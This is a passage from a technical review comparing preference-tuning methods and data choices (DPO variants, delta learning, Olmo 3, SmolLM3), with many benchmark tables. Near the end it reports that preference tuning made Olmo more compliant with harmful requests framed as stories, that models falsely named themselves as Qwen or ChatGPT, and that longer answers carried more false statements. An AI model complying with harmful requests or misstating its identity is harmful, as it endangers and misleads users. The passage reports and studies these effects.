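where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the log-probability of the model's own answer number $i$. This is the DPO loss with an average over $K$ answers in place of a single preferred one. They used 11 answers per prompt, so one harmful answer among them gets only an eleventh of the upward push.

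The experiments trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Reward models scored the trained models' answers for harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better).

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | GPT-4 preferred it to Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
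| DPO on the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.2% |
| DPO, Alpaca's own answers preferred | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |

Alpaca's own answers worked better as preferred answers than the ones annotators had chosen, even with ordinary DPO. That change alone gave about 60% of D²O's advantage in harmlessness over DPO on the human-labelled pairs. However, the dataset with Alpaca's answers also had six times as many answers, which may explain some of the gain. D²O reduced harmfulness further but made the model less helpful. In a small blind test on 200 prompts, two people rated D²O's answers as less harmful than those from DPO on the full dataset, and about as helpful.

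D²O still depends on the quality of the answers it favours. When Alpaca wrote its own answers, it received extra instructions, some of them about behaving morally. Without these instructions, training lowered the harmfulness score only from 1.36 to 1.09. Much of the benefit therefore comes from teaching the model to answer without the instructions as it already does with them. A model that can't write a better answer even with instructions can learn little this way. In a test with a newer model, Phi-3-mini, Duan and colleagues added good answers selected by GPT-4o, and the helpfulness score rose from −2.16 to 0.78 while harmfulness hardly changed.

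The method also needs rejected answers that are reliably bad. In about 16% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, both answers are safe, so D²O trains the model to make a safe answer less likely. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the noise in the rejected answers.

### Limiting the pull of rejected answers

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, address displacement by changing how the loss treats the rejected answer. In ordinary DPO, the loss can approach zero if the rejected answer's probability does, even if the preferred answer has become much less likely. Their version, Bounded DPO, replaces the current model's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture:

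$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

The recommended value is $\lambda = 0.5$, which keeps the mixture from falling below half the rejected answer's starting probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rejected answer can therefore add at most $0.1 \times \log 2 \approx 0.07$ to the margin.

This makes a difference in the earlier worked examples, where two very different changes gave the same DPO loss of 0.474:

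| Change in preferred answer | Change in rejected answer | DPO loss | Bounded DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.474 | 0.570 |
| −3 | −8 | 0.474 | 0.815 |

When both answers become much less likely, the DPO loss can still fall, but the Bounded DPO loss rises above its starting value. For a single pair, the preferred answer provably keeps at least a share $1-\lambda$ of its original probability if the Bounded DPO loss falls at every step. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it can lose at most half. The guarantee doesn't extend to each pair in a large dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss for some pairs rises.

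The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models on UltraFeedback. On IFEval, the smaller model scored 27.15 with Bounded DPO and 25.25 with DPO, while the larger one scored 74.28 and 72.73. On GSM8K, after training on a reasoning dataset, the smaller model scored 29.95 with Bounded DPO and 27.45 with DPO. Bounded DPO scored higher in all three comparisons, but the results come from one run per setting, and IFEval has only 541 prompts.

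Bounded DPO needs no reward model or reviser, but it does need good preferred answers. For a single pair, its loss is lowest when the model always gives the preferred answer, including any mistakes in it. Preventing displacement therefore makes the quality of the preferred answer more important. A loss that protects every preferred answer could be the wrong choice for the existing UltraFeedback pairs, on which APO-down did best.

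Mouiche and Bahi limit the rejected answer's influence only after it has become unlikely. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies $\Delta_l$ in the DPO loss by

$$g = \sigma\bigl(50\,(s - 0.10)\bigr)$$

where $s$ is the rejected answer's typical probability per token, calculated as a geometric mean. At $s = 0.2$ the factor is 0.99 and training is almost ordinary DPO. At $s = 0.02$ it is about 0.02, and the rejected answer has almost no further effect.

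They compared several losses on Pythia-410M using the HH data. Apart from the margin, the figures are changes in log-probability.

| Loss | Growth in margin | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

IPO and Cal-DPO are older variants of DPO that aim for fixed targets instead of an ever wider margin. DPO separated the preferred and rejected answers most, but it also made preferred and unrelated answers much less likely. Cal-DPO avoided most of this drop in likelihood without a gate, so Gate-DPO's advantage over the best older method is small.

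These measurements show where the probability goes, but not whether the model's answers improve. Mouiche and Bahi tested this on only 30 prompts, with GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 as judges. Models trained with the gated losses won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time against models trained with the same losses without a gate. The researchers leave human judgements and standard benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 to future work.

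## Whether training can take a model beyond its preferred answers

A model might go beyond its preferred answers by giving good answers more often than they appear among the preferred answers in its training data, or by writing answers better than any in the data. Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a model to write much better than its preferred answers, but don't say which of these they mean. Their formula for the best DPO model allows a higher share of good answers but doesn't cover answers missing from the data.

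### The formula with three answers

Suppose the starting model gives the good Moon answer 20% of the time, the mediocre one 60% and the bad one 20%. The preferred answers have the same mix, so they are no better than the model's own. The rejected answers are worse, with 10% good, 50% mediocre and 40% bad.

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by the ratio of its share among preferred answers to its share among rejected ones, raised to the power $1/\beta$. The ratios are 2 for the good answer, 1.2 for the mediocre one and 0.5 for the bad one. At $\beta = 1$ this gives

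$$0.2 \times 2 = 0.4, \qquad 0.6 \times 1.2 = 0.72, \qquad 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$$

Dividing by the total of 1.22 turns these numbers back into probabilities. Smaller values of $\beta$ exaggerate the ratios.

| | Good | Mediocre | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model and preferred answers | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Trained model, β = 1 | 33% | 59% | 8% |
| Trained model, β = 0.5 | 47% | 50% | 3% |
| Trained model, β = 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 0% |

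The model improves at every value of $\beta$, although its preferred answers were no better than its own. At 0.1, the value in Pan and colleagues' experiments, it almost always gives the good answer. Their paper also proves that the best DPO model minimises

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_w) - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_l) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

On its own, the term with $\pi_w$ would make the model imitate the preferred answers. The term with $\pi_l$ pushes the model away from the rejected answers, which can take it beyond the preferred ones. The term with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ keeps it close to the starting model. In the special case that Pan and colleagues stress, the last two terms cancel, so the model only learns to imitate the preferred answers.

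Training may not improve the model even when the rejected answers are worse on average. Suppose the rejected answers are 20% good, 40% mediocre and 40% bad. With the rewards of 3, 1 and 0 from the Bradley–Terry example, the preferred answers average 1.2 and the rejected ones 1.0. But the good answer is now equally common in both sets, and the mediocre one has the highest ratio, 1.5. At $\beta = 1$ the trained model averages 1.25, a slight gain. At $\beta = 0.1$ it gives the mediocre answer 99% of the time and averages 1.01, worse than before training.

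This could happen when a developer labels answers by which model wrote them. A larger model may be more reliable than a smaller one but no more likely to give excellent answers. A judge that compares the answers themselves would reduce this risk, because it would prefer a good answer to a mediocre one.

### Good answers that are missing from the data

Suppose the starting model gives a fourth, excellent answer 1% of the time, but this answer is in neither the preferred nor the rejected data. The formula then divides zero by zero for this answer, and the loss doesn't depend on how much probability the model gives to answers outside the data.

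The formula doesn't help much with very rare answers either. Suppose a model writes a correct proof once in a trillion attempts, and the proof is twice as common among preferred answers as among rejected ones. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula multiplies the proof's probability by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ before rescaling, which raises it to about one in a billion.

Whether a model can write something better than the best answer in its data therefore depends on how the network generalises from one answer to another. How well it answers a new prompt also depends on generalisation, since the data contains no answers to that prompt. Geng and colleagues' heading experiment showed that a network can generalise far past its data, though the result was unreadable. Their experiment with pairs from two small Qwen models is more informative, because they ran the model that wrote the preferred answers on the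 same tests as the trained model.

| Test | Starting model | Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the preferred answers | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 | 17.8 | 36.1 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 64.0 | 78.6 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 29.6 | 15.7 | 31.7 |
| MMLU | 66.1 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 79.8 | 87.4 | 81.7 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 63.1 | 42.6 |

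On the first four tests, the trained model beat both the starting model and the model that wrote the preferred answers. It only matched the latter on MMLU, and stayed well below it on programming and competition maths. It beat both models by the most on AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval, where scores depend heavily on how a model answers.

Training may mostly have helped the model use abilities it already had. It probably didn't learn to recall facts from Qwen 2.5 3B, which can recall far fewer of them itself. Sampling many answers from the starting model could help check this. If it sometimes solves the problems the trained model solves, DPO has made existing good answers more frequent, as in the three-answer example.

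### One starting model and two findings

In Geng and colleagues' experiments, the gains levelled off once the preferred answers matched the starting model's own, while in Pan and colleagues' experiments they kept growing. Both groups started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT but did almost everything else differently.

| | Pan and colleagues | Geng and colleagues, 21 pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 4,603 or 41,633 pairs, used twice | 100,000 pairs, used once |
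| Preferred answers | From several models, ranked individually | All from one model per dataset |
| Measure of quality | Reward model's score | GPT-4o's ratings and the writer's benchmark results |
| β | 0.1 | 5 or 10, with length normalisation |
| Learning rate | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5 \times 10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| Result reported | Average of three runs | Best of several settings |
| Main outcome | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of eleven benchmarks |

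Geng and colleagues divide the change in each answer's log-probability by the answer's length, so their $\beta$ of 5 or 10 is effectively smaller than Pan and colleagues' value, even though the number is much larger. For answers of 700 tokens, it acts like an ordinary $\beta$ of about 0.007 or 0.014, roughly a tenth of Pan and colleagues' value. By the formula, this should let the model move much further beyond its preferred answers.

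It also changes how long the model keeps learning from each pair. Suppose the preferred answer's log-probability has risen by 20 relative to the rejected one's. With Pan and colleagues' settings, the margin is 2 and the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. With a length-normalised $\beta$ of 5, the margin is only 0.14 and the weight is still 0.46. But Geng and colleagues' lower learning rate makes each update smaller, so we can't tell from the settings alone which group's models moved further.

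The two studies also tuned their models differently. Geng and colleagues tried six combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ for each dataset and kept the best. Such careful tuning may partly make up for poor data, which would reduce the differences between datasets. Pan and colleagues used the same settings throughout, which may suit some datasets better than others.

In one of Pan and colleagues' experiments, AlpacaEval 2 exaggerates how much more the quality of preferred answers matters than that of rejected ones. On UltraFeedback, better preferred answers added up to 10.7 points to this score, and worse rejected ones added up to 2.9. On the average of the other four benchmarks, the same changes added 2.9 and 2.2 points, a much smaller difference. But on Open Assistant 2, the four-benchmark gains were 2.4 and 0.3. With the gap between preferred and rejected answers held roughly constant,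 better preferred answers added at least 2 points to the average of MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K. Widening the gap while keeping the preferred answers the same added at most 0.3. So the finding that preferred answers matter more doesn't depend entirely on AlpacaEval 2.

Most of Pan and colleagues' preferred answers may have been below the starting model's level, where both groups agree that quality matters. One result counts against this explanation. SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 35.8, and Geng and colleagues found that SFT helped only when the answers came from a model better than the starting model. By that standard, the best answers were well above the starting model's level, at least in what AlpacaEval 2 rewards. Yet improving the preferred answers from high to best still raised the score from 30.9 to 36.5. Geng and colleagues' results would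 predict little change there, unless the high answers were still below the starting model's level.

However, DPO on pairs from the two small Qwen models raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 23.9 points, almost the same as the 23.8-point gain from Pan and colleagues' best-over-worst pairs. It also produced larger gains on GSM8K (7.4 points against 3.6) and IFEval (7.3 against 3.1), but a smaller one on TruthfulQA (10.9 against 15.4). The groups ran the tests differently, and Geng and colleagues had more data and more tuning. Still, gains of this size didn't require a reward model to pick the best of five answers.

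This doesn't refute Pan and colleagues, because answers from Qwen 2.5 3B aren't necessarily worse than the best ones in UltraFeedback, many of which came from 2023 models. The studies seem to cover partly different ranges, but their findings still conflict on whether improving the preferred answers helps once those answers are better than the starting model's own.

### Absolute scores and margins

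In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a third set of experiments with the same starting model. They used eight answers per prompt, four from the starting model and four from other open models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored each answer from 0 to 9, and each experiment trained on 30,000 pairs.

In one experiment, the researchers kept the distribution of quality gaps the same and varied the quality of the answers. Pairs whose preferred answer scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher on average than pairs whose preferred answer scored 6 or less. On Arena-Hard, the difference was 17.1 points. This supports Pan and colleagues' view, but because the gap was fixed, the pairs with better preferred answers also had better rejected ones. The experiment also doesn't test for a plateau unless we know how the starting model's own answers score. When the researchers added a requirement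 for high scores to a pipeline that already selected moderate gaps, the average rose only from 42.6 to 44.0.

In another experiment, which varied the gap, pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 points did best, beating pairs with a gap of 1 by 1.3 points and pairs with a gap of at least 4 by 5.4. Pan and colleagues, however, got their best AlpacaEval 2 result on ordinary pairs when the gap was widest. The choice of prompts may explain the difference. Pan and colleagues used the same prompts in every run on a dataset, but a gap of 4 points can only occur on prompts where the answers vary a lot. *AIR* also finds that such prompts make worse training data, so a wide gap may indicate a poor prompt and not be harmful in itself.

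The studies also disagree about which kind of judge works better. He and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the reward model that Pan and colleagues used. Labels from Llama led to results 1.4 points higher on average. Pan and colleagues found that the reward model worked better than a language model as judge. The two papers therefore mean slightly different things by a "better" preferred answer.

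Another experiment in *AIR* varied the source of each response in the pair. The table gives averages over three benchmarks, Arena-Hard, WildBench and LiveBench.

| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 16.9 |
| Model's own or another model's | The other of the two | 29.4 |
| Model's own, high-scoring | Other models', low-scoring | 23.4 |
| Other models', high-scoring | Model's own, low-scoring | 15.9 |

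The arrangement in the last row left the model slightly worse than before training, although a developer who cared only about good preferred answers might well choose it. The model improved when its own better answers were the preferred ones.

He and colleagues suggest that when one side of every pair comes from the same source, the model learns to tell the answers apart by source instead of quality. But each side of Geng and colleagues' pairs also came from a single model, and most of those datasets worked well. He and colleagues' other explanation, that training suppresses the model's own way of writing, fits more of the evidence. DPO also did badly in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiments when it trained the model to prefer a stronger model's fresh answers to its own, and in Wiliński and colleagues' when it did so without SFT first. SPIN is an exception, perhaps because its reference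 answers came from data the model had already trained on.

### One pair, different models

These results would be easier to reconcile if the same pair could help one model and harm another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that it can. They measure a pair's value by its influence, which estimates how much a training step on that pair would improve the model on a separate validation set. For DPO this is approximately

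$$\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\langle v,\; g_w - g_l \rangle$$

Here $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, and $v$ is the direction that would most improve the model on the validation pairs. The influence is positive when training on the pair moves the model in roughly that direction and negative when it moves the model the other way.

Every part of this except $\beta$ depends on the model. The weight $\sigma(-u)$ is close to zero for a model that already clearly separates the two answers, but not for one that ranks them wrongly. The gradients also differ between models, so the same pair can have positive influence for one model and negative influence for another.

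Zhang and colleagues tested the measure on two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B. They used DPO to train each model on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, sorted the pairs into three equal groups by influence, and continued training on each group separately. Low-influence pairs made the model worse at ranking 300 held-out pairs. High-influence pairs helped at first, but then the model overfitted. The middle group gave the steadiest improvement. The researchers attribute this to the validation labels, which are an imperfect guide to what people want.

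Calculating influence exactly took about ten hours for the 5,000 pairs on the Llama model, so the researchers developed an approximation that took five minutes. Training on the 50% to 64% of pairs that it selected raised win rates by 13.58% on average compared with training on all the data. Some of that gain could come from removing pairs that are bad for any model. The experiment with the three groups also measured how well a model ranks answers, not how well it writes them. But if the researchers are right, how good a preferred answer must be depends on the model and how far its training has progressed.

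### An experiment that would decide the matter

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to vary the quality of preferred answers, the gap and the strength of the starting model independently. A workable design would be:

| What varies | Values |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Three 8B models of different strength from one family |
| Preferred answers | Worse than, equal to or better than the starting model's own |
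| Quality gap | Small, medium or large |
| Ordinary β, without length normalisation | 0.01, 0.1 or 1 |
| Repeated runs | Three of each combination |

This makes 243 runs. Geng and colleagues report that DPO on 100,000 pairs takes four to six hours for an 8B model on one server with H100 chips, so all the runs would take 40 to 60 days on such a server. Trying three learning rates for each combination would triple that time. A few runs with no quality gap would serve as a control.

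Every run should use the same prompts, and several models should contribute to both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that knowing which model wrote an answer doesn't reveal whether it was preferred. One judge could rate the answers used to build the pairs, along with a sample of each starting model's own answers. Other judges, some of them human, should then grade the trained models. Researchers should report the average of the repeated runs, not the best one.

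To find out whether a model has gone beyond its preferred answers, the researchers would have to compare its answers to the test prompts with answers to the same prompts produced in the same way as the preferred ones. On problems with checkable solutions, they should also sample each starting model perhaps 100 times per problem. If the trained model often solves problems that the starting model never solved, it has probably gained a new ability. If it mainly solves problems that the starting model solved occasionally, training has made its good answers more frequent.

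On Pan and colleagues' view, results will keep improving as the preferred answers rise above the starting model's level, even when the gap stays the same. On Geng and colleagues' view, results will level off once the preferred answers pass that level, and the gap will matter more when it is below a certain size. If the pattern changes with $\beta$, both groups may have been right about the settings they used.

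## What happened when weak pairs were used in full training pipelines

Most experiments on both sides of the dispute stop after preference tuning, but a developer who plans to release a model often goes on to reinforcement learning and also cares how the model behaves in use. Developers of closed models publish little about their preference data, so the evidence from complete training runs comes from a few open recipes. The best documented is the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. Its team, which included Geng, adopted Geng and colleagues' rule of preferring a larger model's answer to a smaller one's.

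### The pairs behind Olmo 3 Think

The Olmo 3 Think models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers first trained them with SFT on about 2.3 million examples, most with reasoning generated by two strong open models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For preference tuning, they collected 200,000 prompts and used Alibaba's Qwen3 32B to generate every preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B to generate every rejected one, with no judge comparing the answers.

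*Olmo 3* compares DPO on these pairs with further SFT on the preferred answers alone, using a development version of the 7B model. The table shows the average over ten benchmarks and three of the individual scores. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Model | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, which wrote the preferred answers | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
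| Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected answers | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Starting model | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| After more SFT on the preferred answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

SFT on the preferred answers lowered the scores on all ten benchmarks, while DPO with the same preferred answers raised seven, so the contrast with the rejected answers made a large difference. But the pairs weren't weak, because the preferred answers came from Qwen3 32B. That model beat the starting Olmo model on every benchmark, by 13 points on average, and still beat it on nine after DPO. The result supports the value of a quality gap, but it doesn't show that weak preferred answers are enough. Showing that would require a run with preferred answers from a model no better than Olmo, which the comparison doesn't include.

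The researchers suspect that SFT failed because the preferred answers were worse than the examples the model had already learned from. This is plausible, because they had tested the code in the SFT data and kept only answers that passed, but filtered the preferred answers only by topic and for mentions of other models' names. Even so, the preferred answers came from a clearly better model, and SFT on them still did harm. In their hypothesis, Geng and colleagues identify weak preferred answers partly by the failure of SFT. Olmo 3 shows that SFT can fail for other reasons, so a developer also has to compare the answers with the model's own to tell whether they are weak.

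The larger Olmo model, at 32B, was closer in ability to Qwen3 32B, which wrote its preferred answers, though Qwen3 was still ahead on 15 of 17 scores. DPO improved 14 of Olmo's 17 scores.

### What reinforcement learning added

After DPO, the Olmo team used a version of GRPO, with programs checking the answers where possible and a model judging the rest. To find out whether the DPO stage was still worth having, they also ran reinforcement learning directly on the 7B SFT model. These are the averages over the same ten benchmarks:

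| | Without DPO | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 70.1 | 72.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 74.1 |

Most of DPO's benefit remained after reinforcement learning, with its lead shrinking only from 2.6 points to 2.2. DPO provided a better starting point. In these figures, the improvement from reinforcement learning is slightly smaller after DPO (1.4 points, against 1.8 without it), although *Olmo 3* describes it as greater. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run, so the difference between the two gains could easily be noise.

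The DPO model was also more likely than the SFT model to solve an AIME problem at least once in 32 attempts. The researchers take this as a sign that DPO extended what the model can do, and didn't just make its existing good answers more frequent. Thirty-two attempts are too few to be sure, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 32 about 72% of the time. If the model did gain a new ability, it may simply have learned it from Qwen3 32B's answers.

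Later reinforcement learning reversed some effects of preference tuning. For the 32B model, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 69.1 to 78.6. Reinforcement learning lowered it to 74.2, and a much longer run, released as Olmo 3.1, brought it back to 69.1. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, DPO lowered the score from 37.0 to 34.4, and the longer run raised it to 68.1. So a gain or a seemingly serious side effect of preference tuning may not matter in the finished model.

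### Making the rejected answers worse

The Olmo 3 Instruct models answer without a long chain of reasoning, and their preference data gives better evidence about the gap between preferred and rejected answers. The researchers first tried to update the older method, in which many models answer each prompt and a judge picks the best answer. They used newer models to write the answers and GPT-4.1 to judge them. The new data worked no better than the data from Olmo 2, the previous generation, probably because nearly all the new answers were good, so the preferred and rejected ones hardly differed.

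They then deliberately made the rejected answers worse by using weak models to generate some of the answers and always rejecting the lowest-scoring one. The averages below cover nine benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 51.9 | 23.8 |
| Olmo 2 data | 55.5 | 35.2 |
| Newer models, GPT-4.1 as judge | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models added | 56.3 | 44.4 |
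| The same, with the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 | 46.1 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen3 pairs together | 60.4 | 49.8 |

Worse rejected answers added two points to the average. Adding weak models is unlikely to have improved the preferred answers, so the gain probably came from the wider gap between preferred and rejected answers. This may still be compatible with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of rejected answers matters little. Their theory predicts that a model learns nothing when the preferred and rejected answers are the same, and the modernised data may have been close to that. They also relied mainly on AlpacaEval 2, and worse rejected answers barely changed the score on that benchmark here too (47.5 before, 47.0 after). The gains came mostly from programming and science questions.

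Combining the two kinds of pairs worked best on average, but about 70% of the combined data's advantage over the Qwen3 pairs alone came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. The gain from combining them is therefore less general than it appears from the averages.

### SmolLM3

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a smaller open model, with 3 billion parameters, that can answer with or without a chain of reasoning. For answers with reasoning, its developers generated the preferred answers with Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones with Qwen3 0.6B, the same two models used for Olmo 3. For answers without reasoning, they used the original Tülu 3 pairs. They trained with Anchored Preference Optimization, the method of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, because it did better than DPO in their own tests.

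These preferred answers weren't weak either. The model that wrote them has more than ten times as many parameters as SmolLM3, and the developers had already used its reasoning in the SFT data for subjects where other examples were scarce. Hugging Face was a second team that found such pairs useful, and it reports improvements in mathematics, science, coding, chat and other areas. But it gives no figures for the preference stage and no comparison with SFT on the preferred answers, so it is unclear how much the pairs helped or whether imitation would have done as well.

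The finished preference-tuned model was worse at handling very long texts. The developers blamed this mainly on an earlier stage of reasoning training, and noted that the preference data was also limited to 24,000 tokens. They fixed it by averaging the model's parameters with those of an earlier version that was good at long texts, which got a weight of 10%. Such a loss can arise because no pair is long enough to exercise the skill, and has little to do with which answer in a pair is better.

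### Side effects of the differences between answers

In their July 2026 slides, Geng and Lambert list problems that the original research hadn't prepared them for when they used the method in Olmo 3. The slides are terse and don't include measurements of these problems, but several of the remedies appear in *Olmo 3*.

One problem was that models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Preference pairs can teach this when the preferred answer gives such a name and the rejected one doesn't. For example, when asked who it is, the larger Qwen model might correctly say that it is Qwen, while the smaller one rambles without giving a name. Training on that pair makes the new model more likely to say, falsely, that it is Qwen. The Olmo team removed preferred answers that mentioned other models' identities, but left the rejected answers unfiltered because a mistake there can provide a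 useful contrast. A rejected answer containing the name Qwen might help, since training makes that answer less likely.

Length bias was harder to remove because it runs through the whole dataset. The preferred answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the Qwen3 pairs, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the judged pairs. For chat and for conversations with several turns, the researchers kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This limits the bias but doesn't eliminate it, because the preferred answer can still be slightly longer in most pairs.

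The shorter answers lowered the model's scores somewhat on mathematics benchmarks after DPO, but the team almost always preferred them in its own informal tests. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model trained with the length limit was ahead. The researchers think this is because that stage allowed only 8,000 tokens per answer, and a concise model can fit more useful reasoning within that limit.

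Geng and Lambert also attribute a mismatch in the hallucination results to length bias. The model did better on hallucination tests, but people who used it had the impression that it made things up more often. Both can be true if answers get longer. For example, a model might make 10 factual statements per answer before training, one of them false, and 40 afterward, two of them false. Its error rate would fall from 10% to 5%, but each answer would contain twice as many false statements. The increase also wouldn't show up on a test where each answer is a single short fact.

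When the Olmo team added more programming prompts to the preference data, scores on programming benchmarks fell. A pair teaches the difference between its two responses, which may have little to do with the prompt's subject. If both models solve a programming exercise correctly, their answers may differ only in comments or formatting, and adding more such pairs trains the model on those details rather than on writing correct code.

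More data didn't always help either. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and a logic puzzle test peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on an AIME test were still improving at that point. The peaks agree with Geng and colleagues' theorem, in which a useful push becomes harmful if it goes on too long. No single stopping point was best for every test, and the team treated the number of pairs as a setting to tune, like the learning rate.

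### When the weaker SFT model ends up ahead

Geng and Lambert describe one SFT model that scored lower than another before DPO but far higher after both were trained with it. A team that kept only the best-scoring model at each stage would have discarded the one with the better final result.

They don't explain the reversal, but a difference in style could produce it. If one SFT model scores higher mainly because it writes long, thorough answers, preference pairs that favour length can teach the other model to do the same, while making the first model's answers rambling. The first model's higher SFT score would then have come from something DPO would have taught anyway. The same pairs may also have suited one model better than the other, as Zhang and colleagues' work on influence suggests.

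The practical remedy is to keep several candidates and choose between them later. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the researchers ran reinforcement learning on two DPO models, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but seemed better in use, and then chose between the results. Doing the same with SFT models means running DPO on each, which takes more compute but is the only way to see whether their ranking reverses.

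### Other open recipes in 2026

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reuses Olmo 3's preference pairs on a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, a router sends each token to only a few of many subnetworks, and training normally includes a mechanism that keeps the subnetworks about equally busy. At first, DPO left the Instella model less accurate than it was after SFT, though the same recipe didn't harm an ordinary model. The developers had tuned the balancing mechanism for the earlier training stages, which use a much higher learning rate than DPO. Once they switched it off, DPO made the model's answers better and more helpful while preserving its reasoning, which shows that a failure after DPO isn't necessarily caused by the pairs. The claimed benefit is still more modest than Olmo 3's, where the same pairs improved reasoning.

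*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* argues against relying on one pair of models. It covers only preference tuning, without later reinforcement learning. The researchers took the preference data for a small Olmo 2 model, which contained judged answers from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with those of a larger and a smaller model from one family. They tested both kinds of data on six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The original data raised the average score of all six, while answers from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B made three worse and helped the others little or not at all.

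Other pairs of models did little better, including Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, the pair used for Olmo 3. Training Olmo 2 on the original data raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.1 points on average. The preferred answers in those datasets were better than the original ones or at least came from capable models, and the gaps between preferred and rejected answers were wide, so neither property guarantees a good result.

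This conflicts with the Olmo 3 experiments, where the Qwen3 pairs beat the Olmo 2 data by 2.1 points. The choice of benchmarks explains part of the conflict, since the lead shrinks to 0.9 points without AlpacaEval 2, which the later study doesn't use. The trained models and the exact prompts also differed, and nobody has separated these causes. The later study's explanation is that when one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, the answers differ in the same irrelevant ways in every pair. When many models take turns writing both kinds of answer, each model's habits appear on both sides, so they predict the label less well. Using more writers, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the trained models.

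Because Olmo 3 is open, outsiders could also check individual pairs for harm. The Allen Institute, now called Ai2 (2026), reports that the research company Goodfire found that preference tuning had made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as those presented as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one didn't. Labeling answers by model size can easily produce such pairs, because a more capable model may be better at carrying out a request it should refuse. Ai2 doesn't say whether these particular labels came from that rule or from a judge.

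The average safety scores in *Olmo 3* showed little sign of this. DPO raised them slightly for three of the four main models and lowered them by 3.2 points for the 32B Instruct model. Goodfire's method predicts changes in behaviour from the pairs before a full training run, so it can find changes nobody thought to test for. One was that the model became more likely to comply with requests for fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish.
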